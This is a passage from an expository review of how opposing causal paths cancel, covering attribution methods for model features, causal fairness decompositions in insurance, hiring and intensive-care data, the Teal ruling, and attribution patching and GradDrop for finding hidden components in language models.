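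In the third test, a network learned to tell immune cells exposed to interferon-β, a signalling protein, from unexposed ones, using real measurements of 6,941 genes. Causal integrated gradients ranked the transcription factors that respond to interferon higher than two standard methods did, with enrichment scores two to three times as large. The other methods were much better at finding genes whose activity differed between the two groups of cells, which made up 94–100% of their top ten, compared with 34–52% for the causal method. Michiels and colleagues interpret this as evidence that their method finds causes upstream of the response. That is plausible, but the method shifts credit towards the start of the graph by design, which raises its score on this test. They reply that the attributions also depend on the changes in each cell, not just on a gene's place in the graph. Nobody knows the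 true path effects in these cells, so the test cannot show whether any of them opposed each other.

Explaining 5,090 cells took about four hours, including training the surrogate. The method is faster than computing exact Shapley values because its computing time grows at most with the square of the number of features, rather than exponentially. The original demonstration of causal Shapley values used seven features.

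### Effects of one yes-or-no feature

Auditors often care about a single feature, such as sex or race. Ter-Minassian, Clivio and colleagues (2023), in *PWSHAP*, define path-wise effects for one feature with two values. To apply their method, let age be 1 for older drivers and 0 for younger ones, with the same coefficients as before. The analyst compares the two groups twice:

- Among drivers with the same mileage, being older raises the prediction by 0.60.
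- When mileage is unknown, being older raises the expected prediction by 0.04.

The path-wise effect through mileage is 0.60 − 0.04 = +0.56. It has the same size as the indirect effect but the opposite sign, because it measures how much the age effect changes once mileage is known. A reader who took +0.56 as the path's contribution would wrongly conclude that the two paths reinforce each other. The same reversal occurs in Ter-Minassian and colleagues' own admissions example, where women and men apply to different departments.

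When there is an interaction, the result also depends on whose mileage the analyst uses. In the interacting formula, the result is +0.56 at a typical older driver's mileage and +0.96 at a typical younger driver's. Reversing the signs gives the pure and total indirect effects.

Ter-Minassian and colleagues compute the two comparisons by dividing terms in the conditional Shapley value by weights. Each weight is the feature's value minus the probability that it equals 1, given the other known inputs, and it can be very small. If half of all drivers are older, a driver with a mileage of −2 has about a 97% chance of being older. The weight for an older driver is then 0.028, and an error of 0.01 in the Shapley term becomes an error of 0.36 in the effect. In one of their simulations, sex almost always determined the choice of department, and the estimated path effect did not match the theory. They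 suspect that small weights and poor estimates of the conditional distributions caused the mismatch.

In their main simulation, the researchers tested whether the method could tell which of two features, exam result or department, carried an effect of sex on admission. They drew 25 datasets of 200 records for each scenario and divided the results by the standard deviation of the outcome. When only department was a mediator, the path-wise effect was 0.715 for department and 0.059 for exam result. When both were mediators, it was 0.354 for department and 0.948 for exam result. The indirect part of causal Shapley values was about 0.09 in both scenarios, so it could not show which feature was responsible. These results are good evidence that the method can locate a mediator, but they provide little evidence about opposing signs because the researchers reported only absolute values.

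They also averaged each effect over applicants before taking the absolute value, because an individual's path-wise effect can be nonzero even if no path exists. An exam result that sex does not influence still gets a value for an individual if it matters more for one sex than for the other, and these values average to zero. But averaging can also erase the effect of a real path. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, 80% of men and 20% of women apply to department 1, and the rest apply to department 0. Applying to department 1 rather than department 0 raises a man's score by 1 and lowers a woman's by 1. By Ter-Minassian and colleagues' formula, the path-wise effect is −1 for everyone in department 1 and +1 for everyone in department 0. The average is zero, although sex affects every score through department.

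Another error occurs when a mediator depends on other features. If exam results also influence the choice of department, holding department constant creates an association between sex and exam results, similar to the one between breakfast and diabetes. Exam results then have a nonzero average effect even though sex does not influence them. A different definition avoids this error but does not suit the method's other uses, and the researchers leave the problem open.

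Two of their applications to real data look more like cancellation than anything in the other papers. In US census data, a random forest predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Being white had an overall effect of −0.005 on the prediction, but for one divorced white manager the path-wise effect through marital status was +0.361. In German credit data, being male had an overall effect of 0.069 on the prediction that an applicant was a good customer. For one man, the path-wise effect through the size and duration of the loan was −0.237. If age does not alter the effect of sex, this implies that being male lowered his score directly by about 0.17 and raised it through the loan terms by about 0.24.

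However, these results are for single individuals, while the overall effects are averages over everyone. The path-wise effects also mix mediation with interaction. Ter-Minassian and colleagues describe marital status as possibly changing the effect of race, which is different from transmitting it. The results are worth following up, but they do not establish that opposing paths exist in either model.

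The table shows the four methods' results for a driver whose age changes from 0 to 1 and whose U is 0. The path-wise figures use the mileage of a typical older driver.

| Method | Direct, linear model | Through mileage, linear model | Direct, with interaction | Through mileage, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley Flow | +0.60 | −0.56 | +0.40 | −0.76 |
| Causal dependence plots | +0.60 | −0.56 | +0.60 | −0.56 |
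| Causal integrated gradients | +0.60 | −0.56 | +0.40 | −0.76 |
| Path-wise Shapley effects | +0.60 | +0.56 | +0.20 | +0.56 |

### When the graph is wrong

All of these figures assume that age affects mileage. Suppose an analyst leaves that arrow out or draws it backwards. For the driver with an age of 1 and a mileage of −0.3, both Shapley Flow and causal integrated gradients would give:

| Arrow in the graph | Age, direct | Age, through mileage | Mileage, direct | Mileage, through age |
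|---|---|---|---|---|
| age → mileage | +0.60 | −0.56 | +0.35 | none |
| No arrow | +0.60 | none | −0.21 | none |
| mileage → age | +0.46 | none | −0.21 | +0.14 |

Here each feature's direct column covers only the part of its value that its causes in the graph do not explain. Without the arrow, age has no opposing path to offset its direct effect. With the arrow reversed, the opposing paths belong to mileage instead. Every row adds up to 0.39, so checking the total against the prediction will not reveal an error in the graph.

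Michiels and colleagues found that removing or reversing arrows in their graphs made the results worse, while adding false ones did almost no harm. The insurance example suggests that the harm from a false arrow depends on whether the two features are correlated. If they are unrelated, the surrogate learns a coefficient near zero for the arrow. But if age and mileage were correlated only because of a common cause, the surrogate would still learn −0.8, and the analyst would report a path of −0.56 that does not exist. People are also most likely to draw false arrows between correlated features.

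A common cause can also distort the estimated strength of a correctly drawn arrow. In the earlier case of older customers recruited mainly in rural areas, a surrogate would learn a coefficient of −0.5 instead of −0.8. The effect through mileage would then appear to be −0.35, and the total effect 0.25 instead of 0.04.

Path-wise Shapley effects depend only on the data and the model, so reversing an arrow in the graph does not change them. Ter-Minassian and colleagues count this as a strength, since experts who disagree about the graph can interpret the same numbers differently. The numbers are more stable, but their interpretation is still uncertain. The +0.56 describes a causal path if age affects mileage, and a confounding influence if mileage affects age.

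Loftus and colleagues show the uncertainty with a band that covers several candidate graphs. If the analyst does not know whether age affects mileage, the slope of the total curve could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.60, and the slope of the indirect curve anywhere from −0.56 to 0. The direct curve has no band. In an example with breast cancer data, they learned the graph with the PC algorithm and then plotted a random forest's predictions. The algorithm could not determine the direction of the arrow between cell size and cell shape, so they also tried the alternatives. Learning the graph this way is risky when paths may cancel, because the PC algorithm can then miss a connection between two features.

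When a mediator is not among the model's inputs, the consequences depend on where it lies in the causal graph. If the insurer had trained its model on age alone, the best formula would be 0.04·age. No method could recover the +0.60 and −0.56 from that model, because it depends only weakly on age. Now suppose the model uses age and fuel spending, and that older people drive less but own cars that use more fuel per mile. If the data include neither mileage nor car type, the analyst sees only one arrow from age to fuel spending. Its coefficient is the sum of two opposing effects and could be close to zero.

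These methods also can't represent feedback, because none of them allows loops in the graph. To analyze the interferon data, Michiels and colleagues had to remove the loops from a database of gene regulation by deleting 399 of its 12,136 arrows. That is only 3% of the arrows, but feedback is one of the main ways a system produces cancellation as part of its normal function.

### Splitting importance without a graph

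Analysts without a causal graph can still examine which input fields carry information about a feature into the model. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (König, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to do this for a model's performance over a whole dataset. The method first removes all information about a driver by giving the model another person's inputs, then restores only what one variable reveals. For age, this means entering the driver's true age and a mileage typical of that age. The resulting fall in the error is the associative importance of age.

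In the insurance example, with squared error and no noise in the claims, the error is 0.356 without any information and 0.353 with the information from age, so the associative importance of age is only 0.003. To measure how much enters through one field, the analyst withholds the information from that field alone. Withholding it from the age field raises the error to 1.073, and withholding it from the mileage field raises it to 0.980. The two fields therefore score 0.72 and 0.63, each roughly 200 times the importance of age as a whole.

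These scores are twice the squares of 0.60 and 0.56, so they give the size of each effect but not its sign. An analyst can infer cancellation only by noticing that the scores don't add up to the total. König and colleagues also offer a version based on Shapley values, whose parts do add up to the total. It gives +0.048 for the age field and −0.045 for the mileage field. This version shows the opposite signs, but each part is twice the product of the path's effect and the total effect of 0.04, so both parts would be zero if the paths cancelled exactly. The faster version, whose scores don't add up to the total, is better for detecting cancellation.

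The same procedure works in reverse, dividing an input field's importance among the variables that could supply its information. König and colleagues illustrate both directions with a simulated test for prostate cancer. Levels of PSA, a protein in the blood, biased the diagnoses used for training, so the researchers kept PSA out of the model. But cycling raises PSA in the simulation, and the model used cycling as a proxy for PSA. Their method traced PSA's influence to the cycling field and attributed all of that field's importance to PSA. The four graph-based methods could credit PSA only if their graph included it.

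In a second simulation, race and sex affected income both directly and through features such as occupation and work class, while age affected it only through features such as education and working hours. The method correctly identified the features through which each of the three entered the model. Both simulations used linear relationships and normal noise, which make the conditional distributions easier to estimate than they would be in real data. König and colleagues did not compare their method with others or report whether any paths had opposite signs. Like shuffling, the method gives the model combinations of inputs that may never occur together, such as a randomly drawn age with the mileage typical of a different age. In the fast version, the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of features, while the additive version has to sample from a number of combinations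 that grows exponentially.

The lack of a causal graph also limits this conclusion, as it does for permutation importance. The scores of 0.72 and 0.63 show that information about age reaches the model through two fields and mostly cancels, but they don't show that growing older would change a driver's prediction along two causal paths.

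## Does the hidden dependence matter if the effects cancel?

In the insurance example, when a driver ages by one standard deviation and their mileage adjusts, the prediction rises by only 0.04. An insurer could accept that this is the sum of a direct effect of +0.60 and an indirect effect of −0.56 and still see nothing to correct.

### The case for looking only at net effects

The model affects drivers through the premiums they pay, so if premiums barely change with age, it is hard to name anyone whom the model harms. The split into paths also depends on which variables the insurer records. A competitor that recorded U instead of mileage could make the same predictions with 0.04·age + 0.7·U, which has no opposing paths. Finally, large models contain so many offsetting effects that an auditor who treated each one as a fault could not complete the audit.

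Premiums may even be fair only because the model uses age directly. If the coefficient on age were 0.56, the formula would reduce to 0.7·U, and ageing would not change any driver's prediction. The model would then satisfy counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision about a person would have been the same had their sensitive attribute been different. If someone deleted the age term to make the model look neutral, it would no longer meet this standard.

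The argument is right for some questions. An insurer that wants to know how its average prediction will change as its customers grow older needs only the 0.04. In the pill example, a woman who cares only about her risk of clots can use the total effect if her chance of pregnancy is similar to that of the women in the trial. The insurer and the woman are both interested in the system as a whole, expect its surroundings to stay the same, and don't care how the result comes about. The argument weakens when any of these conditions fails.

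### When the surroundings change

Suppose people start retiring later, and older drivers come to drive as much as younger ones. Age no longer affects mileage, but mileage varies as much as before. The offset of −0.56 disappears and the total effect of age rises from 0.04 to 0.60. The variance of the predictions rises to 0.85, as it did when shuffling broke the link, so their correlation with age rises from 0.095 to 0.60 / √0.85, or about 0.65. The link does not have to vanish for the change to be large:

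| Effect of age on mileage | Total effect of age on the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.04 | 0.095 |
| −0.6 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| −0.4 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The model is the same in every row, and so are the separate distributions of age and mileage. A monitoring system that checked each input on its own would therefore find nothing unusual. A check on the predictions would do better, because they become much more spread out.

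The competitor's formula gave the same predictions as the insurer's before the change, but its total effect stays at 0.04 afterwards because it never relied on the link between age and mileage. An auditor who knew only the net effect could not have told the two models apart.

An insurer that knows about the +0.60 and the −0.56 knows which change to watch for and roughly what effect it would have. A defender of net effects can reply that the insurer should instead measure again when conditions change, which works if someone notices the change and the harm is easy to reverse.

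### When only one path is removed

A rule that forbids insurers to use age would remove the direct path but leave the path through mileage. Setting the coefficient on age to zero leaves 0.7·mileage, and the total effect of age changes from 0.04 to −0.56. The disparity would then be 14 times as large and favour older drivers.

The result depends on how the insurer makes the repair. The table assumes that true claims equal the original predictions, so the original formula has no error.

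| Repair | Formula | Total effect of age | Correlation with age | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6·age + 0.7·mileage | 0.04 | 0.095 | 0 |
| Delete the age term | 0.7·mileage | −0.56 | −0.80 | 0.36 |
| Retrain without age | 0.22·mileage | −0.18 | −0.80 | 0.13 |
| Retrain with no correlation allowed | 0.56·age + 0.7·mileage | 0 | 0 | 0.0016 |
| Predict the average for everyone | 0 | 0 | none | 0.178 |

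Deleting the age term makes the predictions worse than having no model. Retraining without age shrinks the coefficient on mileage, because mileage alone predicts claims poorly when age offsets its effect. This reduces the disparity in absolute terms, but the predictions still have a correlation of −0.80 with age because they depend only on mileage.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, study a linear model with the same structure and a binary protected attribute. If the direct effect is α and the indirect effect is βγ, the gap between the groups is α + βγ before the direct effect is removed and βγ afterwards. They score each removal by dividing the change in the gap by the resulting loss of accuracy. With the insurer's coefficients, the gap goes from 0.04 to −0.56. A reader who sees only the change of −0.60 could mistake it for a large reduction.

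When the path effects have the same sign, partial repair narrows the gap, as people expect. Plečko and Bareinboim also analysed the salaries of US government employees in 2018 census data, where removing the direct and indirect effects of gender substantially reduced the gap between men and women. An auditor therefore needs to know the signs of the path effects before choosing a repair.

Even so, the repair may not have made the insurer's pricing worse. If charging people by how much they drive is fair, older drivers should pay less, and −0.56 is the correct difference. Whether 0.04 or −0.56 is the problem depends on which causal paths are legitimate.

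### Splitting a gap between groups

Fairness audits often start from the observed difference between two groups. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, call this the total variation:

total variation = P(outcome | group 1) − P(outcome | group 0)

A common standard, known as demographic or statistical parity, requires total variation to be zero. Unlike a total effect, total variation includes associations that the group attribute does not cause. Zhang and Bareinboim divide it into a direct part, an indirect part and a spurious part, which arises when other factors are linked to both group membership and the outcome.

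In one invented example, a company hires exactly the applicants with more education, in a society where educated people are less religious. It ends up hiring every non-believer and no believers. Religion has no causal effect on hiring, so measures of its direct, indirect and total effects are all zero, and the whole hiring gap between believers and non-believers is spurious.

Their general formula is:

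total variation = direct effect − indirect effect of the reverse change − spurious effect of the reverse change

The reversals account for interactions, so in a linear model the three parts simply add up. In the earlier case of the insurer that recruited its older customers mostly in rural areas, the slope of the predictions on age was 0.25, the sum of 0.60, −0.56 and a spurious 0.21. If older customers were instead slightly more urban, a spurious part of −0.04 would bring the slope to zero, and the model would pass a parity test despite having three separate links to age.

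Zhang and Bareinboim simulated such a case. The total variation was 0.009, while the direct effect was −0.81 and the indirect effect −0.80. These two have the same sign because both are pure effects, and an interaction of about +1.6 must have offset them. Changing either path alone made the outcome much less likely, but changing both left its probability almost unchanged. An analyst who looked only for opposite signs would have missed this cancellation.

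In another of their simulations, all three parts had the same sign and the total variation was 0.352. Removing any one part reduced it, to 0.277 for the direct part, 0.306 for the indirect part, and 0.121 for the spurious part.

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, "causal statistical parity", which requires the direct, indirect and spurious parts each to be zero, so effects that merely cancel cannot satisfy it. Plečko and Bareinboim prove in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that training a model to have zero total variation almost never makes each part zero. For example, the formula 0.56·age + 0.7·mileage meets the weaker standard of zero total variation because its effects of +0.56 and −0.56 cancel.

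The stricter standard can make predictions much less accurate. The only linear formula in age and mileage with no effect along either path ignores both inputs and predicts the average for everyone, with an error of 0.178. Requiring only the net effect to be zero adds 0.0016 to the error. This is a serious point in favour of net effects, at least for people who regard neither path as wrong in itself.

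### Opposing effects in intensive care

In hospital records from two countries, the difference in death rates between minority and majority patients has parts with opposite signs. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) studied deaths in hospital among patients admitted to intensive care. It compared Indigenous with non-Indigenous patients in 1,035,890 Australian records, and African-American with white patients in 38,844 records from a Boston hospital. About 7.5% of patients died in each dataset. The table gives percentage points, and positive numbers mean more deaths among minority patients.

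| Part of the gap | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Indirect, through chronic health, diagnosis and severity of illness | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Spurious, through age, sex and (in Australia) neighbourhood disadvantage | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Observed gap | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The observed gaps in death rates have opposite signs in the two countries, but each part of the gap has the same sign in both. Anyone who compared only death rates would have concluded that the two health systems had opposite problems. In Australia, the absolute values of the parts add up to 5.0 points, but the parts mostly cancel and leave a gap of 0.4.

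Only some of this is cancellation between causal paths. In Australia, the direct and indirect effects leave a harmful causal effect of 2.2 points, and the spurious part offsets most of it. Indigenous patients were on average 13.6 years younger, and younger patients are more likely to survive. In Boston, the direct and indirect effects largely cancel, leaving +0.3 points, so the Boston data match the insurance example more closely.

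The split assumes that ethnicity does not influence age. That is true of date of birth but less clear for age at admission. Plečko and colleagues suspect that chronic illness and poor access to primary care bring minority patients into intensive care at a younger age. If so, some of the spurious part should be counted as causal.

The direct effect of −0.5 may be a sign of worse care before admission, in which case it is not a benefit to set against the harm. Minority patients appear to survive better than equally ill patients from the majority. Plečko and colleagues think it is more likely that minority patients reach intensive care with conditions that earlier treatment would have prevented, so they are less ill than the records suggest. Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely to enter for emergency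 surgery, but 14% less likely to enter for elective surgery. Across 12 combinations of age group and admission type, the apparent protection tended to be larger where the excess of admissions was larger, with a correlation of 0.45, which is moderate support for this explanation.

The balance between the effects also changes over time. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, followed survival for 180 days after admission among 249,958 Australian patients, of whom 10,436 were Indigenous. Non-Indigenous patients' survival advantage grew for the first three weeks, then narrowed, and after day 80 the 95% confidence intervals included zero. Over the same period, the indirect effect kept growing, but the direct and spurious effects offset it. By day 50, the indirect effect had lowered Indigenous patients' survival by almost 3 percentage points, in a group where fewer than 10%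 of patients died.

A health department that looked only at survival after six months would find no clear gap. It would still have reason to act, because the younger average age of Indigenous patients does not make their extra burden of chronic illness less treatable. The estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affects several of the variables at once, and Plečko names remoteness and genetic variation as factors that might.

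### The Adult income data

In other data the observed gap is mostly a direct effect. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, applied the same kind of split to Adult, a widely used dataset of US census records that shows whether each person earns more than $50,000. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to earn less than that. With education as a confounder and weekly working hours as the mediator, the direct effect of gender was about 16 points. The other parts had the same sign, so the overall gap was a good guide to the direct effect.

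The graph has no variable for occupation, so the direct effect of gender includes any effect through the jobs that men and women hold, except what passes through the hours they work.

Berarducci and colleagues then analysed the same data again, this time with family relationship and native country as confounders and hours and occupation as mediators. Now 97% of the gap was spurious, almost all of it through family relationship. The direct effect (−0.5 points) and the contribution of the indirect paths (+1.0 points) had opposite signs but were both tiny. Berarducci and colleagues concluded that there was "no substantial discrimination" under this model.

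The second analysis is much less convincing than the first. The categories of family relationship in Adult include "husband" and "wife", which nearly reveal a person's gender. Gender helps determine a person's category, so family relationship cannot be a cause that comes before gender, and few men and women share a category in which to compare them. The total variation also fell from 19 to 17 points, although it should not depend on the other variables. This is probably because the software smooths its probability estimates, which has a larger effect when there are many rare combinations of values.

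The two analyses show how much the results depend on the choice of graph. An analyst who wanted to clear an employer of direct discrimination could move nearly the whole gap into the spurious part by relabelling one variable.

Berarducci and colleagues also give an example of cancellation by averaging. They estimated the total effect of race on income for six pairs of racial groups. The effects ranged from −0.126 to +0.095 but averaged 0.006. As with the urban and rural drivers, the solution is to report the comparisons separately, and finding the problem does not require path analysis.

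### A court's answer to the net-effects argument

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on almost exactly this argument in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A state agency required candidates for supervisor posts to pass a written exam. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates. The agency then promoted 42% of the Black candidates who passed and 17% of the white candidates who passed. Overall, it promoted 22.9% of Black candidates and 13.5% of white candidates.

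Four Black employees who had failed the exam sued. The state replied that the "bottom line" favoured Black candidates, so the process as a whole had not discriminated against them. *Appearance of Justice and the Bottom Line Defense* (Lasker, 1990), which criticises the ruling, says most federal courts that had considered this defence had accepted it.

The court rejected the defence by five votes to four. The majority held that the law protects individual employees rather than groups, and that treating other Black candidates well did not answer the claims of the four who had failed. The state still had to show that the exam measured skills relevant to the job. Justice Lewis Powell's dissent contains the best legal argument for the other side. He argued that because the employees had used group pass rates to show that the exam was harmful, the state should be free to use group promotion rates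 to show that the whole process was not. Powell wrote that to find an unfavourable impact on Black candidates here "is to ignore reality". Legal scholars were also divided. *The Bottom Line Limitation to the Rule of Griggs v. Duke Power* defends the majority and argues for going further.

The majority's reasoning is persuasive because the harm and the compensation went to different people. The 22 Black candidates who failed got nothing from the high promotion rate among the 26 who passed. In the insurance example, the same driver receives both the direct effect and the offset if every driver cuts their mileage by the same amount with age, but real drivers would differ. An older nurse with a long commute might drive as much as before and pay the full 0.60, while a retired neighbour who had almost stopped driving would pay less overall. The more drivers' responses vary, the more the insurer's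 case resembles *Teal*.

Zhang and Bareinboim consider when a decision-maker may deliberately offset one disparity with another, as in affirmative action. They propose that a direct advantage for the disadvantaged group is "narrowly tailored" if it is no larger than the disparity remaining along the other paths. An offset of up to 0.56 against the mileage path would qualify, but 0.60 would be slightly too large. The agency in *Teal* would fail such a test by a wide margin, because its later choices more than reversed the gap the exam had created.

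### Which paths are legitimate, and who decides?

The correct total effect of age in the insurance example depends on which paths people accept:

| Paths considered legitimate | Total effect of age that should remain |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.04 |
| Only the path through mileage | −0.56 |
| Only the direct path | +0.60 |
| Neither | 0 |

Data on drivers cannot determine which row applies. This assumes that an accepted path should keep the strength it has in real claims. Plečko and Bareinboim impose this condition in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* so that a model cannot exaggerate a disparity along an accepted path. Retraining without age would violate the condition because it shrinks the effect through mileage from −0.56 to −0.18.

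US law distinguishes disparate treatment, where a decision uses a protected attribute, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group. A practice with a disparate impact can still be lawful if the business needs it. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the difference with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where men had a 14% higher admission rate than women. Using gender itself would have been unacceptable, but using the department an applicant chose might be acceptable, even if gender influences that choice.

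Formal definitions differ in how they treat a path that nobody has discussed. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) counts an indirect path as discriminatory only if it passes through a "redlining attribute", such as a postcode that stands in for race. Someone has to list these attributes in advance, and every other indirect path counts as explainable. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes the opposite rule, under which a path is unfair unless it passes through a "resolving variable", one whose influence people have agreed to accept. If nobody has put mileage on either list, the first rule permits a path through mileage and the second forbids it.

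Researchers disagree more sharply about spurious associations. The 2016 framework leaves them out because it covers only causal paths. Zhang and Bareinboim treat them as a possible form of discrimination, since a bank that avoids certain neighbourhoods can exclude a racial group without race causing anything in the graph. Berarducci and colleagues instead take a large spurious part as evidence that gender itself makes little difference. The same 97% could therefore count for or against an employer, depending on which view is taken.

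People also disagree about the right comparison. A driver with an age of 1 and a mileage of 0.5 has a prediction of 0.95. A driver of average age with the same mileage gets 0.35, so being older seems to add 0.60. But the same person at the average age would have had a mileage of 1.3 and a prediction of 0.91, which makes the difference only 0.04. Disparate treatment cases ask how the decision-maker would have treated a "similarly situated" person outside the protected group. Cancellation is no defence if that means a person with the same mileage, but the insurer has almost no difference to justify if it means the same person at a different age.

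Plečko and Bareinboim divide the work between engineers, who measure the effects, and legal experts, social scientists and policymakers, who say which effects society should accept. In practice the two jobs overlap. A company that wants to keep using a path can argue that removing it would reduce accuracy, and *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* notes that some European Court of Justice rulings have accepted a loss of accuracy as evidence of business necessity. The company usually holds the data needed to measure that loss, and its engineers draw the causal graph. In *Teal*, the Supreme Court required the employer to show that its exam was related to the job. A regulator could similarly require an insurer to publish its graph and the effect of each path, so that outsiders could challenge a label such as "confounder" before it hid most of a disparity.

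## How does cancellation hide parts of a neural network?

An insurance model has so few inputs that an auditor can examine each one. A large language model computes billions of internal values, so researchers investigating how it produces an answer first screen its components and then study the few that seem to matter. Screening can miss a component whose paths cancel, and researchers then don't study it. Even partial cancellation can cause this, because the fast methods that make screening practical can be very inaccurate when two large effects have a small sum.

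### Measuring one component at a time

The usual way to measure a component's effect is activation patching. An analyst runs the network on two inputs and records each component's activation, which is the number or list of numbers it passes on. The analyst then runs the network on the first input again, but replaces one component's activation with its value from the second input and recomputes everything later in the network. The resulting change in the output is the component's total effect for that pair of inputs.

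*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair of prompts that name a city and ask for its country. After "Barcelona", the model should predict "Spain". If replacing a neuron's value on the "Barcelona" prompt with its value on the "Beijing" prompt makes "Spain" much less likely, the neuron helps produce the answer.

Each measurement takes a separate forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). A neuron needs a separate measurement at each position in the text because it computes a new value there. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

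Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces the measurement with an estimate:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass, which calculates from the output back towards the input, gives the gradients of all the components. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate every component's effect on the output for one pair of prompts. The analyst can then use activation patching to check the components with the largest estimated effects.

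### A gradient is a sum over paths

Gradients follow the same multiply-and-add rule as path effects in a linear model, with rates of change in place of coefficients. In a transformer, a signal can pass through each later layer or skip around it. A component with 11 layers after it therefore has 2¹¹ = 2,048 routes to the output, even if we distinguish routes only by the layers they pass through. The backward pass adds up the contributions from these routes, so the analyst sees only their sum.

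In a made-up example, patching a neuron changes the output by +1.00 directly and by −0.90 through later layers, so the true total effect is 0.10. A gradient gives the exact effect through a nonlinear path only for tiny changes, and patching often changes an activation a lot, so the estimate for that path will be somewhat wrong. The table assumes the estimate of the direct effect is exact.

| Error in the indirect estimate | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated total |
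|---|---|---|
| None | −0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10% too small | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 10% too large | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| 20% too large | −1.08 | −0.08 |

Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% removes 90% of the total, because the indirect effect is nine times as large as the total. If both effects were positive, the true total would be 1.90, and the same mistake would give 1.99, an error of about 5%. Cancellation makes the total smaller, so the same error is a larger fraction of it, even though the gradient is no less accurate along any path.

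Kramár and colleagues were the first to diagnose this failure in attribution patching. They call the components it hides "brittle false negatives". Overestimates do less harm, because the analyst catches them when checking the top-ranked components with activation patching. A neuron with an estimate of 0.01 may rank below thousands of others and never be checked.

They also found a second source of false negatives, unrelated to opposing paths. An attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, uses weights between 0 and 1. Near either end of that range the gradient is close to zero, so attribution patching predicts little change even when a patch would change the weight a lot. The remedy is to recalculate the weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network. Among attention components in Pythia-12B, an openly available language model with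 12 billion parameters, this remedy accounted for most of the improvement. A small estimate can therefore mean that paths cancel, that a gradient is close to zero, or that the component does little.

### Dropping one layer at a time

To catch brittle false negatives, Kramár and colleagues propose a method called GradDrop, which breaks up the sum:

1. Choose a layer and set the gradient through it to zero during the backward pass. This removes every path that runs through the layer and leaves the others as they were.
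2. Estimate each component's effect from the paths that remain.
3. Repeat this for every layer.
4. Add up the absolute values of a component's estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one.

With L layers, the formula is:

score = (1 / (L − 1)) × Σ |estimate with one layer dropped|

The division uses L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer removes all its paths, so that estimate is always zero.

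If the neuron with an estimated total of 0.01 is in a 12-layer network and its whole indirect effect runs through layer 7, dropping layer 7 leaves the direct effect of 1.00. Dropping the neuron's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten leaves the estimate at 0.01. The score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.10, ten times the original estimate. This score equals the true total only by coincidence. In a 36-layer network, the score would be about 0.04, which would still move the neuron well up the ranking.

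The indirect effect can be spread across several layers. If nine layers each carried an estimated −0.11, dropping any one would leave 0.12, and the score in the 12-layer network would again be 0.10. Taking absolute values before adding is essential, as it was for input features.

GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the analyst reuses intermediate results. This takes far less compute than running a forward pass for every neuron, but more than plain attribution patching. The extra compute has no benefit on prompts where cancellation doesn't affect any important component.

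Kramár and colleagues tested the method on neurons in Pythia-12B with the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. They measured each neuron's true effect by activation patching and compared the resulting ranking with the estimated ones. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly. To check whether cancellation had caused the misses, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 for the three most important neurons that GradDrop recovered. The median ratio was 0.77 among components with any direct effect.

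A ratio of 5.35 means the other paths offset at least 81% of the direct effect, and a ratio of 12.2 means they offset at least 92%. The invented neuron would have a ratio of 10, so the example is realistic for these two. The third neuron has no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain why attribution patching missed it. Two indirect paths may have cancelled instead, but the ratio doesn't measure that. The first two neurons are clear evidence that severe cancellation happens in a trained language model, although two neurons on one pair of prompts are too small a sample to tell how often.

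GradDrop's benefit shrinks when an analyst averages over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues tested 120 pairs of sentences about people's names and a set of prompts that call for "a" or "an". Whether a neuron's effects nearly cancel tends to depend on the prompts, so a neuron with an estimate near zero on one pair usually has a larger estimate on others. They average the absolute values of the estimates, which also prevents positive and negative estimates from different prompts from offsetting each other. They recommend plain attribution patching for neurons over many prompts and reserve GradDrop for single pairs.

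GradDrop is also meant only to recover total effects that are small but real. If the neuron's direct and indirect effects were +1.00 and −1.00, its score in the 12-layer network would be 0.09 and it would reach the shortlist. Activation patching would then measure a total effect of zero, and the analyst would discard the neuron as a false alarm. An analyst looking for exact cancellation should keep such neurons and examine their paths.

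A simpler alternative is to calculate every component's direct effect, which takes little compute. But this misses any component that affects the output only through other components. In a language model, these include every neuron at a text position before the one where the model makes its prediction.

### When the gradient is exactly zero

A small network from Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, shows a case that GradDrop cannot fix. ReLU is a common function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. For the inputs considered here, the network computes:

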